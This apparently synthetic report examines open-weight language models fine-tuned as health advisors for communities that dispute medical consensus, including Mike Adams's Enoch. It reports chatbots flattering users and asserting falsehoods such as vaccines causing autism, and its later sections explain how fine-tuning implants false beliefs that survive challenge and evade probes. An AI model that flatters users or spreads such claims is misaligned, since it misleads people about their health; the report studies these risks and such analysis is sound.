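# Open-weight AI models fine-tuned as health advisors for communities that dispute medical consensus

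## Open models, fine-tuning and communities that dispute medical advice

A community advisor is a chatbot that a community, or someone working on its behalf, builds to give members health advice. Some of these communities are contested health communities, which are organised around a health belief or an illness on which the members disagree with mainstream medicine. A few now have their own chatbots, made by taking a language model that anyone may download and training it further on texts the community trusts. For example, the Consumer Wellness Center, a natural-health non-profit, released *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2 q4 k m* to overcome what it calls the "pro-pharma bias" of nearly all such models.

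These communities dispute the medical consensus, the position that the main bodies of experts share after reviewing the evidence. A government's official advice can differ from that consensus.

### Weights and how to change the answers

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which fragment of text is likely to come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. Whatever the model can do without outside help depends on its weights.

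Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines. Users send their questions to those machines, so the company can monitor the traffic, alter the model or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files. A user who downloads them can run the model on their own computer with no connection to the developer. People often loosely call such models "open source", although most developers don't release the training data or training code.

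Mistral NeMo, a model of modest size, has 12 billion weights. NVIDIA's *mistral-nemo-12b-instruct* describes it as running on a single graphics processor, under the Apache 2 licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and sell the result. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up about 24 gigabytes. Volunteers commonly publish "quantized" copies, which round each weight to fewer bits. A 4-bit copy takes up roughly a quarter of the space of the 16-bit version and fits on a good laptop. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, pointed out in a 2024 report that developers who publish weights can no longer see or control what users do with them, and cannot take the weights back.

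If a parent asks a mainstream AI model, as released, whether a one-year-old should have the measles vaccine, it will normally answer yes and give reasons. Someone who wants it to answer differently can try three methods.

The easiest way to adapt a model is with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. It might tell the model to answer as a naturopath who doubts vaccines. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect disappears when somebody runs the model without it. The model's original training may also conflict with the instructions, so a parent who asks about vaccines may get the naturopath's answer with a warning attached, or a refusal.

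Retrieval changes the text the model is given, and here too the weights stay the same. When a user asks a question, software searches a chosen library and gives the model the most relevant passages to answer from. If the library holds only articles against vaccination, the answer will rely largely on those articles and may well cite them. The operator can change the answers by replacing the library, which can be done in an afternoon.

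Fine-tuning alters the model's weights themselves. The builder assembles a training text, or corpus, often made up of questions paired with the answers the builder wants. Training then resumes on this corpus, which is much smaller than the original training text, and each pass shifts the weights so that wording like the corpus becomes more probable. Afterwards the model's answer about measles reflects the corpus without a hidden instruction or a library, and anyone who copies the model copies the change too. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the original computing because the existing model (the base model) already has grammar, general knowledge and a suitable tone for talking to patients, so the corpus only has to change what it says on the disputed points. Developers use the same procedure for legitimate purposes, such as adapting models to minority languages or to medical note-taking.

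A builder can combine all of these, and a user looking at the chat window cannot tell which of them produced an answer.

### From the developer to the user

Several parties stand between the original model and the person asking for advice. The common terms for them come from Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of companies, academics and civil-society groups.

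The base-model developer trains the original model, at great expense. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, now leads in downloads. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google's open models had 418 million for the year and Meta's had 227 million. Alibaba counted more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives made by outsiders, and it is unlikely to know what most of them are for.

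The person who makes one of those derivatives by fine-tuning, or "model adapter", can upload it to a hosting platform, where others can find, download or run it. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, calls the site the primary global platform for open-weight models since 2019. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in its review of 2025. Models from developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39% of downloads that year, up from 17% before 2022. About half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 200 accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A community advisor will almost certainly be among the rarely downloaded models, but its download count is a poor guide to its audience, since one download is enough to run a public website.

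Visitors learn about a hosted model mostly from its model card, a description page written by the uploader. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* asks for the model's intended uses, limitations and biases, training data and any test results. It also provides a field for naming the base model, so that the site can link a fine-tuned model to its parent. All of this is voluntary. *Building a model card*, Hugging Face's lesson for newcomers, says that they can leave out any section or publish a model without a card. An uploader can therefore publish a model without describing its training data or reporting any tests.

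Most people with a health worry will use a chat site rather than download several gigabytes of model weights. The site's operator runs the model on a server, and users see only an ordinary web page or app. The operator chooses the system prompt, the advisor's name and appearance, and whether to add retrieval. A model host can take over part of this job. Hugging Face, for example, encourages uploaders to attach a demonstration that visitors can try in the browser without writing code.

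One person or group may hold several of these positions, such as fine-tuning the model and running the site. Partnership on AI warns that when different parties hold them, no one may take responsibility, because each party has its own incentives and controls only part of the process. With a health advisor, the developer did not choose the corpus, the host did not train the model, and the operator can say that the model came from somewhere else.

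The same document separates misuse, which is deliberate wrongdoing, from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed action. Someone who sincerely believes that vaccines injure children and trains a model accordingly fits neither category well, though "reckless" is closer. Such a builder sees the work as correcting an error in the base model, and warnings about safe use are unlikely to do much to change that view.

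### Three kinds of dispute

Contested health communities differ a great deal in how much evidence stands against them, and in who bears the cost if they are wrong.

Vaccine refusal involves healthy people, usually children, and a preventive measure backed by very strong evidence. It also exposes others to infection. Distrust of the authorities is far more common than refusal, and an American who rejects federal vaccine advice in 2026 may agree with the medical consensus. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, found in January 2026 that 44% of US adults had at least some confidence in federal health agencies to make recommendations on childhood vaccines. The government had just changed the childhood schedule, and among adults who had heard of the changes, 54% expected them to harm children's health and 26% expected a benefit. Some of the distrust therefore probably came from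 people who wanted the old schedule back. By early March, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had said they would no longer fully follow the federal schedule. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical organisations challenged the changes in court, and a judge temporarily blocked them.

Alternative cancer treatment is different because the patient is already ill and often has a treatment that works but has harsh side effects. The danger is that the patient will replace or delay that treatment. *Mapping the spectrum of health denialism on Polish-language websites* gives examples of what such a patient may read. One site describes chemotherapy as something that "kills more patients than cancer". Another urges readers to give up routine mammograms, claiming that the radiation can cause cancer and that most results are false positives. The researchers coded 110 passages that denied the safety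 or effectiveness of tests, medicines and therapies, and 58 that rejected academic medicine as such. I suspect the mammogram passage is more typical of the genre than the chemotherapy one, because it starts from something true. X-rays do carry a small risk and screening does raise false alarms, but the passage departs from the consensus by exaggerating these problems and advising readers to stop screening.

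A disputed chronic illness may have no proven treatment for patients to refuse. Long Covid is the best-known recent case. *Contested illness and communication* recounts that public-health messages early in the pandemic presented Covid-19 as a mild infection with recovery in about four weeks. People who did not recover shared their experiences online and came up with the name "long Covid". The article groups long Covid with myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), another illness with an uncertain diagnosis and no agreed mechanism. Members of these communities mostly want doctors to recognise and investigate their illness, and in some such disputes patients have turned out to be right.

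Both sides of such a dispute can become more entrenched. *Topical steroid withdrawal* describes patients who report severe reactions after stopping steroid creams. They got little guidance from prominent academics and turned to one another. Researchers then accused them of spreading misinformation, and the article calls the result "reciprocal radicalization". It counts twelve studies of social-media posts about the condition between 2022 and 2025. Five used patients' comments to understand the condition better, six criticised the patients, and one noted only that mentions were rising. The article leans towards the patients, but its main complaint is hard to dismiss: critics faulted patients' videos for not defining the condition or explaining its mechanism, which the scientific literature could not do either.

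The word "misinformation" obscures the difference between a chatbot trained on vaccine-refusal texts, which contradicts good evidence, and one trained on the posts of people with ME/CFS, which may give advice where good evidence is missing.

### Why people look outside the clinic

Researchers who study contested illness use the term "illness dismissal" for when a clinician has no test result to go on and begins to question the patient's symptoms or state of mind. *You can explore it more online*, an interview study of Australian women, includes a 38-year-old with chronic pain who said her doctors always told her to stay away from "Dr Google". She credited her own searching and her persistence in demanding tests with finding the cause of her problems. A small number of the women had largely replaced the doctor's expertise with online research, and went to the doctor mostly for an official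 diagnosis and to have tests ordered.

Patients can turn to online communities even when doctors haven't dismissed them outright. *Long-Term Condition Self-Management Support in Online Communities*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, found that short consultations and the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians kept patients from asking what they wanted to know. Online groups gave them information in plain language, at any hour, from people who had lived with the condition.

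Some people turn to AI or social media for health advice because they cannot afford or get access to a provider. In a KFF (2026) poll of American adults who had used AI for health information in the past year, 19% named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% named having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000, and lack of a provider or appointment was one for 38% of users under 30. A later KFF (2026) poll found that 17% of people who used social media for health advice did so largely because they lacked a provider or could not afford one. Among uninsured users, the share was 32%. *Web and/or MD?* connects these barriers with the rise of the "lay expert", a person who gains a kind of expertise from long experience of a condition and may use it to challenge doctors. Where care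 is expensive or far away, a community of lay experts can look like a workable substitute.

These polls sampled the general public, so they describe the people a contested community might recruit from more than its existing members. Among the public, the most common motive is convenience. In KFF's poll on AI, 65% said wanting quick information or support was a major reason. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) reports on a West Health–Gallup survey in which about three in ten recent users did not want to pay for a visit and roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider in the past. That experience is surely much more common among members of a forum for a disputed illness.

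Distrust is harder to classify, because it may be both a reason people join a community and something they develop after joining. The Polish websites make many claims that could foster it, including that doctors and scientists are easily bought and that fewer patients die when doctors go on strike.

A chatbot can meet most of these needs. It is available at any hour, it costs little or nothing, and users don't have to feel embarrassed in front of it. But it cannot be a fellow patient, and 36% of those who turn to social media for health advice told KFF that a major reason was learning from people with the same condition or similar experiences. A model fine-tuned on patients' own writing might still sound like a fellow patient.

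### What the advisor adds

These communities had plenty of material before anyone fine-tuned a model for them. Anti-chemotherapy sites are free to read, and forum members answer questions at all hours. *It's not all nice and fun* documents how women with contested illnesses recount their daily lives on YouTube and Instagram. A chatbot that repeats a false claim is therefore not necessarily its source.

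The usual way to assess this problem is by marginal risk, the harm that a new technology adds beyond what existing ones already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built a framework around it for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They concluded that research on misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was too limited to show how large the added risk was, and that people who disagreed had often examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also uses marginal risk, and holds that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible. It notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

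The effect of a fine-tuned health advisor depends heavily on what the person would have done without it. A woman with breast cancer who would otherwise have read an anti-chemotherapy website meets the same claims, but the chatbot answers her questions about her own tumour and can keep answering her objections for as long as she raises them, with no sceptical commenters to disagree. If she would otherwise have asked an ordinary chatbot, she would probably have got standard advice, so the fine-tuned model changes the substance of what she is told. A man with ME/CFS who had found nothing usable elsewhere might be better off with the advisor.

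These communities already have websites, forums and influencers. A fine-tuned advisor would add serious harm only if its answers differed from what members would otherwise have read or heard, a fair number of people used it, and they believed it enough to act on it.

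## Health advisors that communities have already built

The best-documented community advisor comes from Mike Adams, a Texan who runs the website Natural News and whose followers call him "the Health Ranger". He has released it under several names, and anyone can download at least one version. A few other chatbots give similar answers about vaccines, but they seem to rely on models owned by others, and their makers disclose much less.

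### From Neo to Enoch

Adams first tried to automate health advice in 2007 or 2008. By his own account, his team scanned more than 1,000 books, and he wrote a program that statistically linked the nutrients they mentioned to diseases. Few people used the resulting site. He concluded that most would rather ask a question in ordinary language than click through layers of data. *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (Respectful Insolence, 2023), by the cancer surgeon David Gorski, recounts this history and the project that followed. In late 2023 Adams promised a chatbot that people could download and run offline, to be released by the end of March 2024. Its corpus would be millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors.

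Gorski, a long-standing critic of Adams, expected the corpus to come from Adams's own websites and wondered whether the "AI" would be an old search program with a new name. He seems to have been at least partly right about the corpus and wrong about the program. Tangermann, in *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions*, relays a June 2025 report by the Australian news site Crikey about a language model called Neo-LLM, whose training text included more than 100,000 Natural News articles. VICE, drawing on the same report, names Adams as the creator and quotes his description of Neo as "the world's largest curated collection" of content that search engines and other models leave out. Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate*, dates Neo's release to 2024 and credits the training to Adams's supporters, so it is not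 entirely clear who trained it.

Adams launched Enoch in July 2025, free and without advertising. In a post that week from Brighteon, his media company, he said it had cost less than $2 million and taken about 20 months. That would put the start around November 2023, close to the original announcement, so Neo and Enoch were probably stages of one project. Enoch covered more than health. Adams offered it to "alternative media" journalists as a research tool on vaccines, the 2020 election and the 9/11 attacks, and to everyone else as a guide to gardening and living off the grid.

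Adams announced Enoch 2.0 in October 2025. It is now at BrightU.AI and has a "wellness coach" on the home page. The coach offers recipes, explains the ingredients of foods and cosmetics, and suggests ways to deal with health problems. Adams told his followers that it knew far more about health and natural medicine than any human doctor.

A month later, Above Phone, a company that sells handsets stripped of Google's software, began shipping phones and laptops with Enoch already installed. According to Brighteon, the model runs on them without a graphics processor or an internet connection, and the phone can take spoken questions. The model produces five or six tokens (word fragments) a second, or about four words, which is close to most people's reading speed. Above Phone's *Using the Right AI for the Right Job* promotes the laptops and notes that customers can also download the model themselves.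 Adams promised a successor for early 2026 with a much larger corpus, including millions of new scientific papers.

### What the model card documents

Adams also led the development of *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2*, which the Consumer Wellness Center offers on Hugging Face. According to its model card, the model was made from Mistral NeMo by supervised fine-tuning on examples of the desired output.

On the card, the Center confusingly credits the model's change of outlook to "very strong vector db alterations". A vector database stores passages as lists of numbers so that retrieval software can find the ones closest in meaning to a question. But according to the card, the model works without retrieval, so the phrase is probably a loose description of changes to the weights.

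According to the Center, the corpus contains more than 100 million pages of scientific papers, books, articles and transcripts, which software selected by "algorithmic classification". It contains no user comments or chat logs. At 400 words a page, the corpus would hold 40 billion words, about eight times as many as Wikipedia, going by an estimate of about 5 billion quoted in Science-Based Medicine, where Gorski also writes. The claim is at least feasible, since by a rough calculation one pass of that much text through a 12-billion-weight model would cost at most tens of thousands of dollars in rented computing, a small part of Adams's stated budget.

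Nobody outside the project can check it, though, because the card doesn't list the titles, include a sample of the text or describe how the software chose it. Adams's other figures don't settle the matter either. For Enoch he has cited more than 10,000 books and "hundreds of millions of pages", while the Crikey figure for Neo was 100,000 articles. These numbers could all be true of different versions, or of different parts of one collection.

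The missing selection rule may matter more than the missing page count. A program that kept only papers favourable to herbs and critical of drugs would produce a heavily slanted corpus of genuine science. A model fine-tuned on it could cite real studies and still mislead people about the balance of evidence.

It is also uncertain whether the card describes Enoch. Enoch has 12 billion weights too, and Gorski quotes a promotional line that puts its corpus at "100M+ pages", so the hosted model is probably Enoch or a closely related model. The version on the website may have extra components. In October 2025 Adams wrote that he had combined Enoch with a large document repository to forecast the effects of tariffs, which sounds like retrieval. If the wellness coach also retrieves documents, it could answer a question differently from the copy on somebody's phone.

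On 15 April 2026, the Hugging Face page showed 734 downloads for the previous month. That figure excludes visitors to BrightU.AI and buyers of the phones and laptops.

### Claims without tests

No independent test of Neo, Enoch or the CWC model appears to have been published. The Center writes that its model outperforms "far larger and more complex models" that use retrieval, but it doesn't name them or give scores. Adams claims that Enoch beats ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, but there are no published scores to support this either.

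The closest thing to an outside assessment is an Australian news report that Gorski quotes in Science-Based Medicine. It describes a graphic, shared on social media before Enoch's release, that compared three chatbots' answers to a question about which "depopulation methods" are now being used on humanity. ChatGPT and Grok cautioned against assuming that anyone was deliberately reducing the population. Enoch's answer listed contraceptives in the water supply, wi-fi radiation, a faked pandemic and weather manipulation. The contrast is striking, but it comes from a single question that presupposed such methods were in use, and readers could not repeat the test.

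Adams chose the sample answers he posted at the launch, and some of his questions were leading. In one Brighteon post, he asks Enoch to explain "why climate change is a junk science hoax", and it gives nine reasons, including a plot to reduce the world's population. A question like that can push most chatbots some way towards agreement, so the example doesn't show how Enoch would respond to a neutral question about the climate or a vaccine.

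Another sample, which Adams presented as a good result, is closer to everyday use. Asked for a medicinal rosemary tincture, Enoch gave a recipe based on strong alcohol and a dose of 2 to 5 millilitres three times a day. The only caution about taking it was to start with less and increase gradually. The answer did not mention pregnancy, other medicines or what the tincture was supposed to treat.

Routine audits don't cover models like these. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests the best-known chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) lists the 11 chatbots tested in May, and Adams's is not among them. That is reasonable for an audit of leading products, but the CWC model would be easy to test. A researcher could download the file, ask it and the original Mistral NeMo the same neutral questions, and compare the answers.

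### Chatbots on undisclosed or rented models

The 2024 presidential campaign of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long linked vaccines to autism, put a chatbot on its website and described it as an interactive FAQ for supporters. WIRED's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr.’s Microsoft-Powered Chatbot Is Back Online* (2024) is the main account of how it worked. Reporters traced the chatbot through the site's source code to LiveChatAI, a company that sells customer-support bots. Microsoft then confirmed that the chatbot used its Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers rent OpenAI's models.

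The reporters thought that the campaign had trained the chatbot on material from its website, but the campaign probably did not fine-tune it. Answers about vaccines and the assassination of John F. Kennedy included the words "based on the context provided", which is typical of a model answering from passages that software has added to its prompt. The reporters asked several times whether vaccines cause autism, and each time the chatbot replied that the candidate, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., believes there is a link. A supporter who trusted him might not have noticed that the chatbot was describing his opinion rather than stating a fact.

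OpenAI had banned the use of its technology for political campaigns. It told WIRED that it had no indication the campaign was building directly on its services. Microsoft said that OpenAI's terms did not bind Microsoft's customers and that the chatbot broke none of Microsoft's own rules. LiveChatAI cited client confidentiality and would not confirm which model it used.

On Sunday, 3 March 2024, after these inquiries, the chat window changed to an error message. Gizmodo's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s AI Chatbot Is Borked* reported that the chatbot appeared to be finished, but it came back after about 24 hours. Neither the campaign nor any of the three companies answered WIRED's questions about why it had gone or returned, so the outage is not clear evidence that an AI company shut down a vaccine-sceptical bot.

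Much less is known about the chatbot that Steve Kirsch, a technology entrepreneur and anti-vaccine campaigner, publicised in 2024. It answered that vaccines cause autism. Vaxopedia, a paediatrician's website about vaccines, concluded that Kirsch or a friend had "almost certainly" fed it anti-vaccine literature, and challenged him to publish the sources. That conclusion is a sensible guess given the chatbot's answers, but "fed" could mean fine-tuning, retrieval or pasting articles into the prompt.

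By late 2025 Kirsch was using Alter AI, a subscription service advertised as independent of corporate control. In April 2026 he published its response to his proposal that doctors prove the childhood vaccine schedule safe by taking every dose in one sitting. The response called his post "powerful" and his reasoning "razor sharp". Gorski, writing in Science-Based Medicine, then asked the service whether vaccines cause autism. The answer, which is false, was that there is "compelling" evidence that they do in some children. Gorski is a declared opponent and his test was informal, but his question was neutral, so the result is better evidence than any of the samples Adams has posted.

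Gorski could not establish who runs Alter AI or which model it uses. When he asked several mainstream chatbots, three found no named founders, and Gemini gave a chief executive's name that he could not confirm. The chatbots' answers also suggested that Alter AI is a "wrapper", a website that passes questions to other companies' models. If so, a system prompt could explain the slant on vaccines without any fine-tuning. The evidence that it is a wrapper is thin, since it comes from chatbots summarising whatever they could find online.

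Alter AI's answers are also sycophantic on subjects other than vaccines. In *Testing alter.systems*, Duntemann, a technical author and science-fiction writer, describes asking the chatbot about himself after reading about the service in a newsletter by Robert Malone. It praised his work at great length, but it said his stories had appeared in a magazine that had never bought one and credited him with a title he had never used. He subscribed even though he suspected that it was "buttering me up" so that he would do so when the free questions ran out.

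Uncensored AI is a more general product, and the evidence about it concerns politics. In *Uncensored AI*, Thomas and Schumann report that a June 2026 NewsGuard study found influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X had posted screenshots of the chatbot endorsing conspiracy theories, such as that Donald Trump had staged the attempts on his life. The two reporters ran their own tests for the broadcaster Euronews, and in one the chatbot denied the Holocaust. It sometimes gave a more careful answer when they repeated a question, so a single screenshot is a poor guide to its usual behaviour. Neither set of published examples includes a health claim, though it would be reasonable to expect similar answers about vaccines or cancer.

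NewsGuard traced Uncensored AI to the entrepreneurs Jason Dick and Troy Weber, who founded it in Omaha, Nebraska, in February 2023. Which model it runs on is harder to establish. In the blog post *What is Your View on Uncensored AI?*, a user asked the chatbot what it ran on and got a long answer about a "custom, proprietary" design. A language model cannot reliably report how its developers built it, and an operator can put any reply to that question in the system prompt. The chatbot could therefore give the same answer whether its model was entirely original or a lightly altered free one.

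There are probably other advisors that have drawn even less attention. For example, in The Remedy Revolution Podcast's *An AI for Informed Consent?*, Chris Downey presents a chatbot linked to VaxCalc, his vaccine-sceptical website for parents. The podcast's description does not name the underlying model.

### Who could switch them off

Shortly before the Kennedy episode, OpenAI cut off the developer of a bot that used its models to imitate another presidential candidate, Dean Phillips. When outsiders do not know which company supplies a bot's model, they cannot tell whom to ask to take similar action.

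| Advisor | Where the model runs | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Enoch or the CWC model, downloaded | The user's own phone or computer | Only the user |
| Enoch at BrightU.AI | Servers that Adams has not described | Adams, or whichever company hosts the site |
| Kennedy campaign chatbot | Microsoft's cloud, through LiveChatAI | The campaign, LiveChatAI or Microsoft |
| Kirsch's 2024 chatbot | Undisclosed | Its operator, and the model's supplier if the model was rented |
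| Alter AI | Undisclosed, possibly several companies' servers | Its operator, and perhaps those companies |
| Uncensored AI | Undisclosed | Its founders, and the model's supplier if they rent one |

In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on an abusive message board. It could similarly remove the CWC model's page. New users would then have to find the file elsewhere, and Adams already offers Enoch for download on his own site. Mistral also cannot take back the base model.

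Adams presents this as the main attraction, telling followers in the Brighteon post that with the model on a phone, "NO ONE can stop you". But if he found that Enoch was recommending a dangerous dose of an herb, he could fix the website that day, while the copies already on people's phones and laptops would go on recommending it until their owners replaced the file.

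## How training on a corpus changes what a model says

How firmly a fine-tuned advisor keeps its slant when challenged depends on the claim. In experiments, models trained on false documents kept defending plausible falsehoods through several rounds of challenge, but they were much less firm on claims that contradict basic science.

### From documents to answers

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. When a builder trains the model on documents, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, for a passage of T tokens is

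L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here θ is the set of all the model's weights and xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is larger when the model gives a lower probability to the tokens that come next in the text.

Suppose a base model is given the text "Bake the cake at" and assigns "350" (degrees Fahrenheit) a probability of 0.80 and "450" a probability of 0.01. If the document continues with 350, the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If it continues with 450, the loss is about 4.6. The training software then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. After enough recipes that call for 450 degrees, the model might give that number a probability of 0.5, which lowers the loss to 0.69. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a wrong recipe changes the weights in the same way as a right one.

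After training a model on the documents, builders often train it on question-and-answer pairs. The formula is the same, but the sum usually covers only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to answer such questions rather than to write them. Roughly speaking, the documents change what the model treats as common knowledge, while it learns how to reply to a user from the pairs.

Training documents also affect a model's tone. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three general models with three medical versions and found almost no difference in overall risk to patients. All six averaged between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the kinds of risk differed. Models that had continued their training on biomedical text gave patients less information about dosing and sounded more confident, which the paper attributes to the style of the text.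 A medical model trained on selected patient conversations did not pick up the confident tone.

Researchers can build the training pairs from a community's own posts instead of writing them by hand. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024) matched each tweet from diet and body-image communities with a stock request such as "What would you tweet?" *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) used GPT-4o to turn material from Reddit communities into questions and answers, which cost about $5 for the diet forums.

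### A small correction to a large matrix

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A typical one might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, and a model has hundreds of them. Adjusting every number is expensive, so many builders use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices:

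W′ = W + BA

If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, each contains 65,536 numbers. The total, 131,072, is 0.8% of the number in W. The product of B and A has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. But A reduces the 4,096 numbers that represent a token to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the correction has a rank of 16, meaning it can act in only 16 independent directions.

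The restriction matters less than one might expect, probably because fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the base model already has. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) normally used a rank of 64 to implant false claims, but a rank of 1 worked as well when the model was trained on the documents ten times instead of once. In the example above, a rank-1 correction would have 8,192 numbers.

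LoRA also saves memory during training. For each weight being trained, the software usually stores the direction of the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. With common settings this takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 192 gigabytes for a model with 12 billion weights. LoRA needs this storage only for A and B. After training, the builder can publish A and B as a small separate file, or add BA to W and publish a complete model with the same size and speed as the original.

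### Twelve billion weights on a laptop

A 4-bit number can take 16 values. To store weights this way, software divides them into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the weights in one block run from −0.08 to 0.07, for example, it can space the 16 values 0.01 apart, so that a weight of 0.0337 becomes 0.03. The whole model then takes up

12,000,000,000 weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 6,000,000,000 bytes

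or 6 gigabytes. The scales add to this, and popular formats keep some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision, so a real file is closer to 7 or 7.5 gigabytes. The model also needs working memory for the conversation, perhaps another gigabyte for a few thousand words. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has room for all of this and its ordinary software.

Speed is a tighter limit. To produce each token, the computer must read nearly all the weights from memory. An ordinary laptop can read perhaps 50 to 100 gigabytes a second, which allows about 7 to 14 tokens a second at best, so the five or six tokens a second that Brighteon reported for Enoch are believable.

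### How deeply a false claim takes hold

A model could repeat a claim from its corpus without using it anywhere else. Researchers test for this with synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one model writes articles, textbook passages and news stories set in a world where a false claim is true, and another model trains on them. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 such documents, or about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Researchers in this field mostly use "believes" to mean that a model behaves as if a claim were true.

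To test generality, the researchers set tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The fine-tuned models' answers were generally consistent with the false claims, except for the most absurd ones. A health advisor that behaved like this would also make mistakes on questions its corpus doesn't cover. If it had absorbed the claim that a vaccine is dangerous, it might leave the vaccine off a checklist for a trip abroad.

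The team tested robustness by telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asking them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most implanted claims survived, and the fine-tuned models' replies often defended them with details from the synthetic documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in another model, Qwen3-32B. In one case, Qwen's reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

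The team had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the best one. The prompted model used the claim in its work much as the fine-tuned model did, but often dropped it when challenged. A parent who argues with a prompted advisor therefore has a fair chance of hearing the base model's view of vaccines, while a fine-tuned advisor may give more reasons to refuse them.

The team also used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes as it reads them. The probes classified most implanted claims as true, but they also classified claims that came only from a prompt as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted claims, could still identify most of the false ones.

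| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
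| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim, since the probe may have picked up some quirk of synthetic text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the opposite doubt, arguing that a model with an implanted belief might be playing a role, or might hold the belief only in some contexts. The model fine-tuned on the gravity claim, for example, used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A user who asks a health advisor for a treatment plan and then for a critique of it might likewise get opposite answers.

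The probability that the base model assigned to a claim before training was a good predictor of whether training would succeed. Disputed health claims vary widely in plausibility. A false figure for a drug's side effects resembles the claim about Roman concrete, and would probably be easy to teach the model. The claim that germs don't cause disease is closer to the one about gravity, and would probably be more difficult to teach. The claim that vaccines cause autism is harder to classify, because the base model was trained on many articles that make it and many that rebut it.

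The one medical claim among the 24 was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous backing before its US approval. In fact, the approval was controversial and the drug later left the market. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes brought up their implanted claim where it didn't belong. When asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, for instance, one model cited Relyvrio as an exemplary case and gave an impressive trial result. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data made this rarer but did not eliminate it. An advisor trained on little besides material about vaccine injuries might similarly bring up vaccines when asked about a child's rash.

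### Why a poor source can still persuade a model

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular, and found no clear difference in how firmly models adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly mattered much more.

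*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models given conflicting documents in a prompt consistently preferred those from more reputable sources. Its test cases were invented and equally plausible, so the result may not carry over to medicine. Still, it suggests a practical difference between retrieval and fine-tuning. An advisor that uses retrieval can weigh a blog against a journal if its library contains both, while a fine-tuned one has only its altered weights, which don't reliably record where a claim came from.

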